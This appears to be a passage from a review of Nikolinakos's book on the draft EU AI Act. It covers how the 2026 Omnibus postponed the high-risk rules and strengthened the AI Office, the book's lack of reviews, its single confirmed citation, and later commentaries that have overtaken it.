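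The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council did so on 29 June, according to its final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May for both adoptions, which appears to be a mistake. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

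| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
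| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Nikolinakos's section on standards therefore describes a system that has barely started to work. The book's roughly 170 pages on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them and duties along the supply chain mostly cover rules that no company has to follow yet.

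The Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in using AI, narrowed the class of "safety components" that can make a product high-risk, and moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law. It didn't change the definition of an AI system or Articles 51 to 55 on general-purpose models.

It also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and act on complaints made under Article 85. In 2023 Hoffmeister predicted a power struggle between supporters of national and of central enforcement. The draft Nikolinakos analysed relied mainly on national authorities, so his pages on governance are now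 out of date, especially for the largest AI companies.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The criticism is largely fair for the high-risk requirements, because the Omnibus postpones and trims them but keeps nearly all of their substance. The new ban and the AI Office's powers are harder to call cosmetic, though neither would please someone who thinks there is already too much regulation.

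A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before its new deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

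## How has the book been reviewed and cited?

Searches for Nikolinakos's book by title and DOI (its permanent identifier) found no independent review. They found one publication that certainly cites it, a 2024 article that uses four of its pages to help define a word. A review may still exist, since many law journals are behind paywalls and nobody has checked them individually.

### Reviews

The book's timing may have discouraged reviewers. Anyone who received the hardback in July 2023 and spent six months on its 741 pages would have finished after the negotiators reached their deal in December. An editor would then have had to decide whether to publish a review of a book about a superseded draft. But the length alone could also explain the lack of reviews.

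The existing praise comes from the publisher, whose description of Nikolinakos's book says that he "painstakingly compares" the drafts and examines the Parliament's amendments with "extraordinary detail". An Austrian legal bookseller reprints this text without attribution, so a shopper could easily mistake it for the shop's own opinion.

According to the same listing, Nikolinakos features prominently in the rankings of The Legal 500 and Chambers. Rankings of lawyers are not evidence about the book, however, because a partner can be very good at handling telecoms licensing disputes and still misread a Council amendment.

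The lack of a review matters most for the publisher's claim that the policy arguments are "carefully balanced". A reviewer could test this by comparing, for example, the 27 pages on live facial recognition with the submissions of police authorities and civil liberties groups. Without such a check, the claim is the publisher's advertising, with no independent assessment to support it.

### The one confirmed citation

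In the citing article, *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework* (2024), Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia of Tallinn University of Technology asked how well the final draft of the AI Act matched the ethics and policy documents that came before it. Their question is close to Nikolinakos's own subject.

They started with 17 EU documents and picked out three as foundational: the 2019 ethics guidelines, the 2020 White Paper and the Act itself. They listed terms from the first two under three headings, "trustworthy AI", "human-centricity" and "ecosystem of excellence". They then counted how often each group of terms appeared in the Act and read the articles where the terms were most common.

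The authors cite Nikolinakos twice, both times on "excellence" and both times to pages 217–220 of his chapter on the White Paper. The first citation is in a footnote in the introduction, where they say that trustworthiness, human-centricity and excellence all feature in the academic literature and cite only his chapter for excellence.

The second is a definition. Göksal and colleagues quote Merriam-Webster on the ordinary meaning of the word, then say they rely on Nikolinakos's understanding of technical excellence in engineering and software development. They paraphrase this as building durable, efficient and cost-effective systems to high standards of coding and design.

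This definition is odd for the purpose. In the White Paper, an "ecosystem of excellence" meant investment, research and cooperation between countries, and the authors describe it that way themselves a few pages later. The terms they count under that heading include "investment", "sandbox" and "member states", but nothing about the quality of code. They count "reliability" and "robustness" under trustworthy AI instead. The definition, which appears in two footnotes, therefore has no effect on the results.

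It isn't clear that Nikolinakos meant the word in this sense either. The cited pages seem to be the few that cover the Commission's plans for investment and research, a somewhat unlikely place for a definition of good software engineering. The definition is worth checking against the book before quoting it.

The paper uses the book as background, without disputing anything Nikolinakos wrote or building on his comparison of the drafts, which takes up most of the book.

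They searched Scopus, Web of Science and the databases of several publishers, including Springer, for work published between 2021 and 2024. Out of thousands of results, they judged seven publications relevant enough to discuss. Nikolinakos's book is not one of the seven, although they had evidently come across it. They criticise the seven for relying on the Commission's first draft and for each concentrating on one type of source, whether ethical principles, policy or legislation.

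The second criticism wouldn't apply to Nikolinakos, who covers all three types in one volume. The first would apply only in part, because he follows the Council's text up to December 2022. He could also have filled a gap in their survey, since none of their 17 documents is a European Parliament resolution and he gives a chapter to the draft regulation that the Parliament wrote in 2020.

### The "editor" label and the missing count

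Göksal and colleagues cite the chapter as if it came from an edited collection, with Nikolinakos as both the chapter's author and the book's editor. The book's title page lists only him and doesn't call him an editor. This probably happened because Springer gives each chapter its own DOI, as it does for collections with many contributors, and reference software may then fill in an editor. The mistake is harmless in itself, but a reader who sees "(ed)" may wrongly expect a range of authors and views.

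The separate DOIs also make citations harder to count. The Tallinn article's bibliography gives the DOI of Chapter 5, so a count for the whole book might miss that citation. No citation count with a clear source and date was found for the book or its chapters. One citation is confirmed, but the true number is probably higher.

### A history that leaves the book out

A more recent overview of the Act, Federico Ferri's chapter in Schepisi, Capuano and Lattanzi's *An Introduction to Digital Data Law in the EU* (2025), doesn't cite Nikolinakos, although the two cover some of the same ground. Ferri, who teaches EU law at the University of Bologna, includes a section on the preparatory works, from the Commission's 2018 strategy through the ethics guidelines and the White Paper to the draft of April 2021. Nikolinakos covers the same documents in more than 300 pages.

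This isn't much of a snub, because Ferri cites no secondary literature for that history and links directly to the official documents. He does recommend five works for general reading on the Act, all from 2024 or 2025. By then, a lecturer compiling a reading list had plenty of books on the enacted law to choose from.

Ferri does cite some work published well before the Act was final. He cites Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 paper for the "Brussels effect", the idea that EU rules spread abroad because companies want access to the EU market. He takes the related term "aterritoriality" from a 2021 article by Luciano Floridi. Both works offer an idea that another author can use in a sentence.

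The same thing happens over much longer periods. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, cites a 1992 essay on "epistemic communities" from the journal *International Organization*.

A comparison of draft texts is harder to cite like this. An author who wants to show what the Council proposed in December 2022 will normally cite the Council, even if they found the passage in Nikolinakos's book. Practising lawyers, who are probably the book's main readers, may consult it for years without publishing anything that cites it. The low number of known citations is therefore weak evidence about how much people use the book, though it suggests that the book has had little influence on academic debate.

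### "For years to come"

The publisher predicted that the book would "establish itself as a reference resource to be consulted for years to come". More than three years later, there is little evidence that it has. Lawyers can also now choose among several books about the law as passed, which makes the prediction less likely to come true, whatever the book's quality.

One is *The EU AI Act*, a commentary by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), which Globe Law and Business published in October. At 501 pages, it is about a third shorter than Nikolinakos's book. Its description, which is as promotional as Springer's text, recommends it to businesses that want initial guidance and calls it "an indispensable tool" for lawyers and judges. Feiler, Forgó and Nebel could work from the Act's final wording and article numbers, which is a clear advantage.

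Forgó had already co-edited another commentary on the Act, with Pehlivan and Valcke, in 2024. In 2025, Springer published a volume edited by Raposo in the same series as Nikolinakos's book. By then, contributors could assess the compromises that Nikolinakos could only try to predict. A commentary by Malgieri and others followed in 2026 and could also draw on the Act's first year or so in operation.

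These later authors could draw on documents that did not exist when Nikolinakos finished writing. Ferri's 20-page chapter, for example, covers the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI and on prohibited practices, the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI.

Ferri also draws on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by Meta. The Court held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken data protection rules, as long as the authority cooperates with the data protection authorities. Ferri expects similar reasoning to apply where several authorities in one country enforce the AI Act. The judgment was given on 4 July 2023, three days before the hardback came out.

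The later books are also going out of date quickly. Ferri writes that most of the Act will apply from 2 August 2026, which was correct in November 2025, but the Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules. Feiler, Forgó and Nebel published a month before the Commission proposed that change. The *MARLA* paper, from September 2026, already lists the amending regulation in its references. The Malgieri commentary may also be out of date if its authors finished it before July 2026.

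The Tallinn article also has this problem, even though it criticizes earlier work for relying on the first draft. It uses a version of the final text from before the EU renumbered it, so it places the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 52a to 52e instead of 51 to 56.

A large part of Nikolinakos's book concerns what the institutions proposed up to early 2023, which later amendments can make less relevant but not wrong. Authors writing about the finished law sometimes simplify how it came about. Ferri, for example, credits the European Parliament with the right to complain under Article 85, although the Council had adopted a text that included such a right six months before the Parliament settled its position. A reader who wanted to know which institution first suggested the right could start with Nikolinakos's section on complaints.
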